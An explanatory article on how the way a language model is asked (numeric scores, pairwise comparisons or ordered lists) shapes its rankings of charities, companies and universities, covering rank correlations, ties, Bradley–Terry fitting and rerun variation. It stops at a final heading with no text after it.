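# How the way of asking affects language-model rankings of organizations

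## What is being compared when a language model and experts rank the same organizations?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rank charities by the good they do, companies by how responsibly they behave, and universities by quality. Researchers sometimes compare such a ranking with one made by experts and treat the differences as evidence about the model. How good that evidence is depends on what each ranking measures and how the researchers got the model's answer.

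In an invented example, an evaluator ranks six charities by lives saved per dollar and puts the Net Fund, which hands out mosquito nets, first. A researcher gives a language model the same six names and asks it to rank them from best to worst. The model puts the Net Fund fourth, and the researcher concludes that the model is biased against it.

Whether this is right depends partly on what "bias" means. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), a study of how models score journal articles, calls a model biased if it tends to score some topics higher or lower than human experts do. On that definition, any systematic gap is a bias, even if the experts are at fault, and the study raises the possibility that experts who mark down qualitative research are the biased side. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) quotes a more demanding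 definition from Ferrara (2023), which refers to "systematic misrepresentations, attribution errors, or factual distortions". On that definition, the Net Fund's fourth place doesn't show bias unless someone shows that the model got something wrong.

### What the experts rank by

Every expert ranking uses a criterion, and two rankings of the same kind of organization can use quite different ones. GiveWell (2026), a US nonprofit that researches charities, currently recommends four. It aims to find the programs that save or improve the most lives per dollar (GiveWell, *Our Top Charities*, 2025). For grants made in 2022–2024, it estimates the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for Malaria Consortium's medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 for New Incentives' cash payments for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation's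 mosquito nets.

GiveWell's *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2025) advises against taking its cost-effectiveness estimates literally, although anyone could use them to rank charities. It also says that there may be many better giving opportunities that fail GiveWell's criteria or that GiveWell doesn't know about. So a model that ranks an unlisted charity above a listed one does not strictly contradict GiveWell.

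Charity Navigator, another US evaluator, scores charities on roughly 45 to 50 metrics in four areas (accountability and finance, impact and measurement, leadership and planning, culture and compensation). It uses tax forms and data that the charities report themselves, and converts the total into zero to four stars. Sound governance therefore earns a charity points that it would not earn in a ranking by lives saved per dollar. The comparison also depends on the date of the rating, because Charity Navigator's *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) announced a shift from scoring "participation" to scoring "quality". A model that learned from older web pages could match last year's stars but disagree with this year's.

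The same goes for companies and universities. A credit rating from S&P Global is an opinion on how likely a borrower is, relative to others, to repay its debts in full and on time, and the agency states that its ratings do not address investment merit. CDP (2026), a charity that runs an environmental disclosure system, put 899 companies on its 2025 A List, about 5% of those it scored. According to CDP Turkey's *CDP 2018 scores are released*, the scores reflect how detailed and complete a company's answers are, as well as its awareness, management and progress. A company can have an excellent credit rating and miss the A List without either body being mistaken. In the QS university ranking, academic reputation counts for 30%, citations per faculty member for 20% and employer reputation for 15%. A model asked for "the best universities" has no particular reason to apply those weights.

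### Three ways to ask the model

The researcher also has to choose an elicitation format, the form in which the model must answer. Three are common:

- For a numeric score, the model gives one organization at a time a number on a fixed scale. Sample prompt: "On a scale of 1 to 10, how many lives does the Net Fund save per dollar, compared with other charities?"
- In a pairwise comparison, the model picks which of two organizations is better on some criterion. Sample prompt: "Which saves more lives per dollar, the Net Fund or the Vitamin Fund?"
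- For an ordered list, which the literature calls "listwise", the model ranks several organizations in one answer. Sample prompt: "Rank these six charities by lives saved per dollar, highest first."

Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, used scores from 1 to 5 and pairwise comparisons to grade what companies wrote about their emissions targets. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used pairwise comparisons and ordered lists to rank "entities" whose type they did not disclose. For the pairwise comparisons, they asked which of two entities "has the most positive impact on the world", and for the lists, they asked for a ranking that began with the one "best for the world overall".

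Only the ordered list is already a ranking. Scores must be sorted, and pairwise choices must be combined with a statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model, which turns many choices into one strength value per organization.

A pairwise comparison becomes a forced choice when the model may not answer "equal" or decline. Slama and colleagues told the models that preferences can be subjective, asked for a reasonable selection anyway, and repeated a question up to 100 times until the answer named exactly one of the two entities. This keeps the data complete, but a model with no preference between two organizations still picks one, and its choice then looks like a preference. That apparent preference would be an artifact, meaning that it comes from the way of asking and not from the model's assessment of the organizations.

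### Measuring how far two rankings agree

A rank correlation expresses the agreement between two rankings as a number from -1 (one is the exact reverse of the other) to 1 (they are identical), with values near 0 for rankings that have nothing to do with each other. These are the two rankings of the six invented charities:

| Charity | Evaluator's rank | Model's rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
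| Net Fund | 1 | 4 | -3 | 9 |
| Vitamin Fund | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vaccine Fund | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Well Fund | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| School Fund | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelter Fund | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's rho starts from the differences in rank. For n organizations without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Then, again without ties,

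τ = (C − D) / (n × (n − 1) / 2)

Six charities make 15 pairs. The two rankings agree on twelve pairs and disagree on three, which pair the Net Fund with each of the three charities that overtook it. Kendall's τ is therefore (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

Because rho squares the differences, one large move lowers it more than several small ones. Suppose the model had instead swapped first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth. That also reverses three pairs, so tau would still be 0.6, but rho would rise to 0.83. A rho from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a tau from another. Both formulas also need adjusting for ties, which are common in expert ratings. The A List, for example, does not rank its 899 companies against one another.

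With only six organizations, a random ranking would match the evaluator's at least this well about 7% of the time, because 49 of the 720 possible orders differ from the evaluator's on three pairs or fewer.

The coefficient does not show which organization moved. In the example, the whole disagreement concerns the Net Fund, but a reader cannot tell that from 0.66. The coefficient also does not reflect the level of the scores. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five language models graded one another's work on assessing the risk of merchants. When the graders knew which model they were grading, their grades were 0.46 points above the average of 26 human experts, a gap the study calls "bias". If a grader added the same 0.46 points to every score, the ranks would not change, and neither would the coefficient.

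Experts don't fully agree with one another, so a correlation of 1 between model and expert scores is not always a sensible target. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compared model scores with expert scores for grant proposals rather than organizations, but the comparison has the same form. The average Spearman correlation was 0.22 and the highest was 0.33. These are low, but the highest was 56% of the correlation between the human reviewers, which implies that the reviewers' own scores correlated at only about 0.6.

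### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose the researcher's arithmetic is correct, and the Net Fund is first in one ranking and fourth in the other. This difference could mean four things.

It could be random variation. Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. The Net Fund might have come second on another try.

The Net Fund's rank could be an artifact of how the model was asked. Its name may have been at the bottom of the prompt, or the model might have put it first if asked for numeric scores instead of an ordered list. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a difference for ten universities. Qwen-2.5 put Cambridge first when asked directly, but an automated procedure with several agents running on the same model put it last. The two Qwen orders have a Spearman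 correlation of just 0.16 with each other, while each correlates at more than 0.6 with the published order in the same table (which the caption attributes to QS and the first row to US News). Someone who saw only one of the two orders could report with equal confidence that Qwen ranks Cambridge high or low, depending on which one they saw. The table gives one order per procedure, so some of the difference may be random variation. Conclusions about charities can depend just as much on how the model is asked. *The AIs Seem Like EAs* (2026) inferred from two prompts that leading models lean toward effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, but its author later added that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than expected.

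Or the model may have answered a different question from the experts'. The evaluator ranked charities by lives saved per dollar, but the researcher asked for "best to worst". A model could reasonably take "best" to mean largest, best run or widest in reach, and the Net Fund might well be fourth on any of these. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks companies by having models choose between two at a time. One of the questions is which company the model trusts more "to be a force for good in the world". The Center presents the results as the models' own preferences, not as facts about the companies. Such a ranking would differ a great deal from a list of credit ratings because the two measure different things.

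A model and experts may also rank organizations differently because they have different information. Chuang and colleagues compared CDP's A List with the grades their model gave companies based on their answers to two questions about emissions targets. The A List also takes into account dozens of other questions. Companies on the list tended to get higher grades, but the researchers had not expected the grades to separate them cleanly from the rest. A listed company with a poor grade may have earned its place through its answers to the other questions.

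The remaining possibility is that the model really disagrees with the evaluator. It applies the evaluator's criterion and has comparable information, but still ranks the Net Fund fourth. Only this kind of gap is evidence of the model's view, meaning an assessment that stays the same when irrelevant details of the question change. In the other cases, the same model might have agreed with the evaluator on another try, in another format, or when asked the evaluator's own question.

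Even when a model and experts really disagree, the disagreement doesn't show who is right. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had models and human experts rank 30 new ventures before anyone knew the outcomes. The experts' rankings correlated with those of the best models at about 0.2 to 0.58, and the experts agreed no better among themselves. The best models' rankings were closer to the actual outcomes than the experts' were, so a researcher who treated the experts as the standard would have counted the models' better forecasts as errors.

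All four explanations would produce the same table, in which the model ranks the Net Fund fourth and the evaluator ranks it first. They differ in what would happen if the researcher asked again. If the cause is random variation, the Net Fund's rank would change even with an identical prompt. If it is an artifact, the rank would change with the format or the order of the names. If the model misunderstood the criterion, mentioning lives saved per dollar in the prompt would correct the misunderstanding. A real difference would remain after all of these changes. More than one explanation can apply at once. The Net Fund might lose one place because of its position in the prompt and two because the question was vague, and the correlation would still be 0.66.

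## How do scores, pairwise choices and ordered lists each become a ranking?

Sorting scores, combining pairwise choices and copying down an ordered list can each affect the final ranking in ways unrelated to the organizations. Few experiments on these steps use organizations, so most of the evidence in this section comes from experiments in which models judge texts, such as essays, chatbot answers and political advertisements.

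### Numeric scores

Scoring 20 charities takes 20 prompts. The model sees only one charity at a time, so adding a twenty-first doesn't change the other scores.

When asked for scores, models use only a few of the available numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call this "heaping" in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. They asked models to rate how negative campaign advertisements were on a scale from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. This is probably because some numbers are more common in the training text. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent. Different models also heap on different numbers. When Licht and colleagues had models score the fear of immigration in survey answers, the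 agreement between Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Models' scores often bunch near the top of the scale. In *You're Hired* (2026), a model interviewed ten candidate models and gave each 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models form hypotheses, reports that 95–98% of the scores in scientific fields were 4 or higher on a 1–5 scale. Essay scores bunch in the middle instead. All 18 models in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) used a narrower range than human raters did. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1.

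A narrow range of scores doesn't affect a ranking if the order stays the same, but it produces ties when the model can answer only in whole numbers. In *IdeaReward* (2026), which compares automatic judges of research ideas, models limited to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same rating in more than 40–60% of pairs.

### What ties do to the correlation

Suppose a model scores 20 charities, giving seven a 9, six an 8 and seven a 7. The experts rank all 20 without ties.

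Twenty charities make 190 pairs. The groups of seven contain 21 tied pairs each and the group of six contains 15, so 57 pairs are tied. Now suppose that the model agrees with the experts on every one of the other 133 pairs. The simple form of Kendall's tau, called tau-a, divides by all 190 pairs:

τ-a = (133 − 0) / 190 = 0.70

Tau-b adjusts for ties. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses this formula:

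τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T) × (C + D + U))

C and D are again the numbers of pairs in the same order and in the opposite order. T is the number of pairs tied only in the model's scores, and U is the number tied only in the experts' ranking. Here T is 57 and U is 0, so τ-b = 133/√(190 × 133), or about 0.84.

The model has never contradicted the experts, yet its correlation with them cannot exceed 0.70 or 0.84, depending on the formula. The gap below 1 comes entirely from the three numbers, but a reader who expected a correlation of 1 would mistake it for disagreement.

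Breaking the ties doesn't solve the problem. If the researcher breaks them at random, about half of the 57 pairs will be in the wrong order, and tau will again be about 0.70 on average. Spreadsheets and programming languages often leave tied rows in their original order, which can be worse. If the researcher's file lists the charities in the experts' order, the sorted scores will reproduce that order within each tied group, and tau will be 1.

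### Averaging over the possible scores

A finer scoring scale does not always reduce ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time. With nine possible scores, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. With 99 possible scores, the rates were 20% for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B.

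The choice of scale also changes the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 different scales and converted all the grades to a 0–100 range. On average, 14.2% of the grades differed by more than 10 points from the grade on a 0–5 scale. In a follow-up with more tests, the share was 19.9% for tasks that call for judgment, such as grading a piece of writing, and 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers. Rating a charity is closer to the first kind. Scales with awkward endpoints changed the grades most. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, an average of 81.5% of the grades differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale, compared with 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7.

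A better remedy uses information that the written answer leaves out. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Usually the researcher sees only the token that the model ends up writing. The probability-weighted average uses the probabilities of all the scores on the scale:

score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

Here s runs over the scores on the scale and P(s) is the probability of each. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities corrects for any probability on words that are not scores. This is how it works for two of the invented charities:

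| Charity | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Likeliest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net Fund | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Vitamin Fund | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.7 |

The most likely score is 8 for both, so a researcher who recorded only that score would have a tie, but the averages put the Net Fund ahead. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that two different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score, and that recording only that score discards the difference.

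The discarded difference carries information. When two chatbot answers had the same most likely score, Wang and colleagues found that the weighted average picked the answer labeled as better 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. If the tied answers had been equally good, both figures would have been near 50%. Across models, formats and datasets, the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores based on probabilities usually did better, though the best scale varied with the model and the dataset.

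Averaging the possible scores by their probabilities makes little difference when a model gives nearly all the probability to one score. Llama-3.3-70B did this with the campaign advertisements, so its averages still clustered on a few scores. Asking for an explanation before the score can also concentrate the probabilities. On one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's width when the model gave an explanation first. Companies that sell access to closed models may also reveal only some of the probabilities, or none. Researchers can then ask the same question many times and average the answers, which approximates the same quantity but costs more.

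### Pairwise comparisons

The simplest way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is to count wins. That is fair if every organization meets every other equally often, but an organization that happened to face weak rivals would come out too high. The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponents into account. It gives each organization i a positive strength p, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

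An organization with strength 4 should beat one with strength 2 in two thirds of their comparisons. Only the ratios matter, so 40 and 20 mean the same as 4 and 2. This makes it hard to compare the spread of strengths with that of scores. *Before the Action* reports that head-to-head comparisons spread its contestants over 345–490 rating points while direct scores spread them over less than one point, a "compression ratio" of 430 to 725. Most of that ratio comes from the choice of units, so the ceiling effect in the direct scores is better evidence of compression.

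To see how a fit works, suppose a model compares three charities, 30 times per pair, with each name first in half of the prompts:

| Pair | Observed wins | Wins predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Net Fund – Vitamin Fund | 18–12 | 20–10 |
| Net Fund – Well Fund | 26–4 | 24–6 |
| Vitamin Fund – Well Fund | 18–12 | 20–10 |

The fit looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. No formula gives them directly, but a short calculation, repeated a few times, does. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, describes one that gives the same results as the traditional method and is over a hundred times faster in some cases. Writing wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j, it replaces each strength in turn with

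new pᵢ = [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] / [Σⱼ wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

All strengths start at 1, so every fraction is ½ at first. The Net Fund's new strength is (18 × ½ + 26 × ½) / (12 × ½ + 4 × ½) = 22/8 = 2.75. The Vitamin Fund's update already uses this value:

(12 × 2.75/3.75 + 18 × ½) / (18/3.75 + 12 × ½) = 17.8/10.8 ≈ 1.65

The Well Fund then gets 0.76. Dividing all three strengths by the Well Fund's gives 3.63, 2.18 and 1. A second round gives 4.05, 1.98 and 1, and further rounds settle on 4, 2 and 1. With these strengths, each charity's predicted number of wins (44, 30 and 16) equals its actual number, although the predictions for individual pairs don't match exactly.

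The mismatch comes from the model's first assumption, that a single strength per organization explains all its results. Under that assumption, if the Net Fund beats the Vitamin Fund two to one, and the Vitamin Fund beats the Well Fund two to one, then the Net Fund should beat the Well Fund four to one. In the example it won 26 to 4 rather than 24 to 6, a difference that could easily be chance. A larger mismatch might mean that the language model used a different criterion for that pair. In an extreme case, the language model's choices form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of strengths can reproduce.

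Bradley–Terry also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but 30 answers from one language model are not. If the wording of the prompt favors the Net Fund, it probably does so every time, so a margin of error that treats the 30 answers as independent will be too small.

Newman's formula also has difficulty when the language model consistently picks the same organization. If the Net Fund wins every comparison, the formula's denominator is zero and the Net Fund's strength grows without limit. Statisticians handle this by adding a penalty for extreme strengths. The Net Fund still ranks first, but its lead depends on the penalty.

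Answers of "equal" are easier to include. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a model compare options such as films and wines on qualities such as emotional depth, and counted a "negligible" difference as half a win for each side. These comparisons consistently produced better ratings than asking the model to rate each option separately.

In an older alternative to Bradley–Terry, devised by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, an organization's perceived quality varies between comparisons along a bell curve, and the organization perceived as better wins each comparison. The results are usually close to Bradley–Terry's. To win two thirds of the time, the Net Fund must lead the Vitamin Fund by 0.43 standard deviations of the difference between them. If the Vitamin Fund leads the Well Fund by the same amount, the Net Fund leads the Well Fund by 0.86 and has an 80.5%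 chance of beating it, compared with 80% under Bradley–Terry. The main advantage of Thurstone's approach is that some versions let the width of the curve differ between organizations, which suits a language model whose answers are steady for famous charities but erratic for obscure ones.

Some researchers use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo updates the ratings after each comparison, so the same results in a different order can produce different ratings. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent rankings among the problems of using Elo to compare language models. With a complete set of answers, there is little reason to use Elo, because a Bradley–Terry model can be fitted to all of them at once.

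### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A full set of comparisons among n organizations covers n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs two prompts because the order of the names can affect the answer. If each prompt is run once, this would take 380 prompts for 20 charities, 9,900 for 100, and 807,302 for the 899 companies on CDP's A List.

Not every pair has to be compared. As long as a chain of comparisons connects all the organizations, Bradley–Terry can estimate the result for two that were never compared directly. The largest dataset that Licht and colleagues used covers only about 1% of the possible pairs, or about 22 comparisons per text.

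Researchers can pick those pairs at random or adaptively, by choosing each pair based on the answers so far. Comparing an obvious winner with an obvious loser adds little information, so adaptive methods mostly compare organizations that seem closely matched. Merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, needs at most 69 comparisons to order 20 charities, while comparing every pair takes 190.

When earlier answers determine which pairs are compared next, an early mistake can affect every later comparison. Suppose the Net Fund loses its first two comparisons by chance. A method that matches organizations with similar records would pair it with weak charities next, and a method that eliminates losers would drop it. Merge sort never asks about a pair twice, so one chance answer can misplace several charities. Irrelevant details, such as which name comes first, are also most likely to decide the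 answer when two charities are close. For a study designed to detect artifacts, it is safer to choose pairs at random and ask about each pair in both name orders.

### Do the extra prompts pay off?

Licht and colleagues tested whether pairwise comparisons give better measurements than scores. They used three collections of American political texts: 334 survey answers rated for fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements rated for negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings rated for grandstanding. People had already compared pairs of texts in each collection, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices served as the reference. Five open models from the Llama and Qwen families then scored the texts and compared them in pairs, with each method tried once without examples and once with five. The researchers tested the results on 100 texts per collection.

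These are the Spearman correlations with the reference for two of the models, with five examples in the prompt:

| Model and format | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, pairwise | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, weighted scores | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weighted scores | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

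Weighted scores did at least as well as pairwise choices in every case, and much better for the small Llama model on two of the three tasks. The differences for immigration fear are small enough to be due to chance. Comparing more pairs would probably not have closed the gap, since doubling the number of pairs for the immigration texts made little difference.

This reverses the usual finding for people, who tend to be more reliable when they compare than when they score. But the advantage of scoring depends on the weighting and the model. Licht and colleagues also report that pairwise comparisons beat plain scores, although their main table includes only weighted scores. In Wang and colleagues' tests on chatbot answers, GPT-4o was more accurate when it chose between two answers (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), whereas smaller models often did better with separate scores.

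A reference built from human choices also contains errors. Licht and colleagues had four annotators judge 60 pairs of immigration texts on which Qwen's scores and the reference disagreed most sharply, without telling them which method had produced which order. The majority sided with Qwen in 41 cases and with the reference in one, and the other 18 had no winner. Two of the annotators also wrote the paper, and the pairs were deliberately extreme, so this doesn't mean that Qwen was better overall. But errors in the reference partly explain why its correlation with Qwen's scores was below 1.

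It is unclear how far any of this applies to organizations. A model can judge a campaign advertisement's tone from the advertisement alone, but a charity's name provides almost no information, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Ordered lists

An ordered list takes a single prompt. A language model writes from left to right, so each name it chooses depends on the names it has already written. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, describes an idealized version of this process. It draws each name from those remaining, with probability proportional to the name's strength. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the Net Fund comes first with probability 4/7, and the Vitamin Fund then comes second with probability 2/3. The order from strongest to weakest therefore appears in only 38% of lists, although it is the most likely order. Real models may depart from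 this pattern. After writing a malaria charity, a model could continue with other malaria charities because they are similar, and it normally can't go back and move a name that it placed too high.

An ordered list hides the ties that scoring produces. A model that distinguishes only three levels of quality among 20 charities must still give each one a different place. The list would put all 57 tied pairs from the earlier example in order, and readers couldn't tell which places reflected a difference in quality that the model had distinguished.

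The model may also leave out a name, repeat one or add one that wasn't in the prompt. The researcher should check every list for these errors and decide in advance how to handle them. Asking again is the cleanest solution, whereas putting missing names at the bottom treats an accidental omission as a low rating.

Longer lists give more opportunities for such errors, but there is no established maximum length. As a rough guide, *You're Hired* showed its interviewing model up to ten transcripts side by side, although it asked for scores. It did this to separate ten candidates that had all received 9 or 9.5, and told the model to give different scores unless the answers were indistinguishable. For longer lists, a researcher can split the organizations into overlapping groups and use the shared names to join the results. With either method, an organization's place depends partly on which others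 the model saw with it.

A single list can be a fluke, so it is better to collect several, shuffling the names each time, and combine them. The usual way is to average each organization's ranks and sort the averages. Suppose the Net Fund comes first in four lists and sixth in the fifth, while the Vitamin Fund comes second in four and first in the fifth. The Vitamin Fund ends up ahead (an average of 1.8 against 2.0), although four of the five lists put the Net Fund above it. Sorting by median rank would put the Net Fund ahead. So would Kemeny's method, which picks the order that reverses the fewest pairs across all the lists, provided the other charities keep the same order throughout. An average also hides how much the lists vary. A charity that alternates between first and sixth gets 3.5, the same as one that alternates between third and fourth.

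Another option is to break each list into pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model. A list of 20 charities yields 190 pairs from one prompt, while asking about each pair separately in both orders takes 380 prompts. The 190 pairs from a list are far from independent because they all come from a single answer, so treating them as separate comparisons would make the ranking look much more certain than it is.

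For 20 organizations, the formats compare as follows. Whether they produce the same ranking in practice is a separate question.

| | Numeric score | Pairwise comparison | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for one complete round | 20 | 380 (190 pairs in both orders) | 1 |
| Ties | Common with whole numbers, rare with weighted averages | None within a forced choice, possible in the final strengths | None, even where the model has no preference |
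| Dependence on the other organizations | None if the model scores each one alone | Strengths are relative to the set | The model sees the whole set and its own earlier choices |
| Typical failure | Scores heap on a few numbers | One strength per organization doesn't fit the choices | Missing or repeated names, arbitrary order among near-equals |

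## How much does the ranking vary when the question stays the same?

Suppose the Net Fund moves two places in the ranking when a researcher shuffles the names in the prompt. If it can move just as far when the researcher sends the same prompt twice, the shuffling may have had no effect. Random variation is therefore the baseline for measuring every other effect.

A model's "temperature" controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Researchers can often set it to zero, so that the model picks the most likely token each time, but some variation can remain. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which commercial models answered identical prompts differently at temperature zero, and others that traced part of this variation to rounding in the models' arithmetic.

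### Asking for the same recommendations again

In January 2026, the audience-research company SparkToro published a test of how often chatbots repeat their recommendations. Its partner in the study, Gumshoe, sells tools that track how AI models mention brands, and SparkToro has since launched a feature that suggests prompts to track. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers entered 12 fixed prompts into ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports 2,961 runs in total, 60–100 for each prompt on each platform.

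Fewer than 1 in 100 repeats returned the same list of names, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 returned it in the same order. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a recorded talk about the study, co-founder Rand Fishkin estimated that Google's AI would need about 124 runs to repeat a list and 1,429 to repeat one in the same order.

These figures make the answers look more erratic than they are, because an exact match is a very strict test. If ten hospitals each appeared in 90% of a chatbot's answers and ten others each appeared in 20%, all independently, a reader could tell after a few answers which ten the chatbot favors. Yet two answers would contain exactly the same names only 0.3% of the time. Requiring the same order is stricter still. With the Plackett–Luce strengths of 4, 2 and 1 from the previous section, even two lists of the same three charities would have the same order only a quarter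 of the time.

The lists varied much more than how often each name appeared in them. The three most common brands for each prompt appeared, on average, in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's. ChatGPT named the hospital City of Hope in 69 of 71 answers about cancer care but put it first in only a third of them. Fishkin concluded that positions in such lists are random and that marketers should ignore them. City of Hope's results don't quite support this, since a random order would put it first less than a third of the time in any list of more than three names. A name's average position over 71 answers is much more informative than its position in a single answer, which means little.

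The volunteers used their own accounts and settings, so some of the variation may come from differences in location, chat history or model version. The chatbots' answers could also differ in which names they included and how many. When a researcher supplies 20 charities to rank, only their order can vary. The SparkToro figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a ranking of supplied names would change.

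### One provider asked twice, two providers asked once

The Jaccard index measures how much two lists overlap. It is the number of names that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. If two lists of five have three names in common, they contain seven different names, and the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) used the index to compare the brands that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models recommend. Across 215 shopping and business prompts in four batches, the average overlap between the two providers was 0.35. All four named authors work at Unusual, and both of their papers are about marketing to AI.

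Two runs with the same model, prompt and settings give different lists, so the right baseline for the overlap of 0.35 between the two providers is the overlap between repeated runs, rather than 1. In *Paraphrase Brittleness*, Jack and colleagues ran each of 50 prompts 30 times on the same day with each of four model configurations. The average overlap between two runs of the same prompt was 0.50–0.61, depending on the configuration. Only the drop from that range to 0.35 can be due to the change of provider.

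Two lists of equal length with an index of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their names. Two runs of one model therefore share roughly two thirds to three quarters of their names, and the two providers share about half. The difference between the providers is real, but much smaller than "two thirds" suggests.

The 0.35 is not strictly comparable with the rerun figures, because it comes from sets that combine several runs per provider, while the rerun figures compare single answers. But the conclusion still holds, because Jack and colleagues found an overlap of 0.33 when they paired single answers from the two providers to the same prompt.

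Random word choice was only one source of variation between reruns. The models also searched the web before answering, and the sets of websites they found overlapped by only 0.40–0.74 from one run to the next. Two other language models then extracted the recommended brands from each answer. Their lists overlapped by 0.65–0.67, so some of the apparent instability may come from the extraction. Raising the reasoning effort changed the rerun overlap only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54 for OpenAI's model and from 0.61 to 0.59 for Anthropic's.

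A study that ranks charities without web search would avoid two of these sources of variation, so it can't use 0.50–0.61 as its baseline. The researcher has to measure the baseline by rerunning the study's own prompts with the same model and settings. The baseline also depends on the question format, since a single pairwise question can get nearly the same answer every time.

### Several models reading the same company's words

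When models rank organizations from memory, they may differ because they learned different things. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, removed most of that difference by giving seven models the same text from 1,946 earnings calls in 2024, in which executives of large American companies answer analysts' questions. Each model scored every call on 13 measures, using the same definitions and scales and a temperature of zero.

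The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It ranged from 0.85 for sentiment (how positive the answers sounded) to 0.32 for integrity and 0.23 for the share of words that were specific, such as names, dates and amounts of money. The last figure is surprisingly low given that the prompt spelled out a counting rule, but the models were bad at counting words. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47.

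In other cases the models mentioned the same topic but scored it differently. When Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs in its explanation but gave a score of 0. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify which scores to trust. For calls on which both models in a pair were relatively confident, the average correlation was 0.48, slightly lower than for all calls.

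On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from some calls scoring higher than others across the models. Another 33% came from some models giving higher scores than others across the board, which doesn't affect a ranking. The remaining 32% came from particular models scoring particular calls unusually high or low, which does. This last share includes random variation, but at temperature zero most of it probably reflects different readings of the text.

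Newer models agree with each other somewhat more. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with models from September 2026. The correlation between OpenAI's and Google's models rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers answered and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific words. For sentiment, it was already 0.91 and barely changed. A ranking from one model is still evidence about that model, so a researcher who wants to write about language models in general needs rankings from several.

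### Experts disagree too

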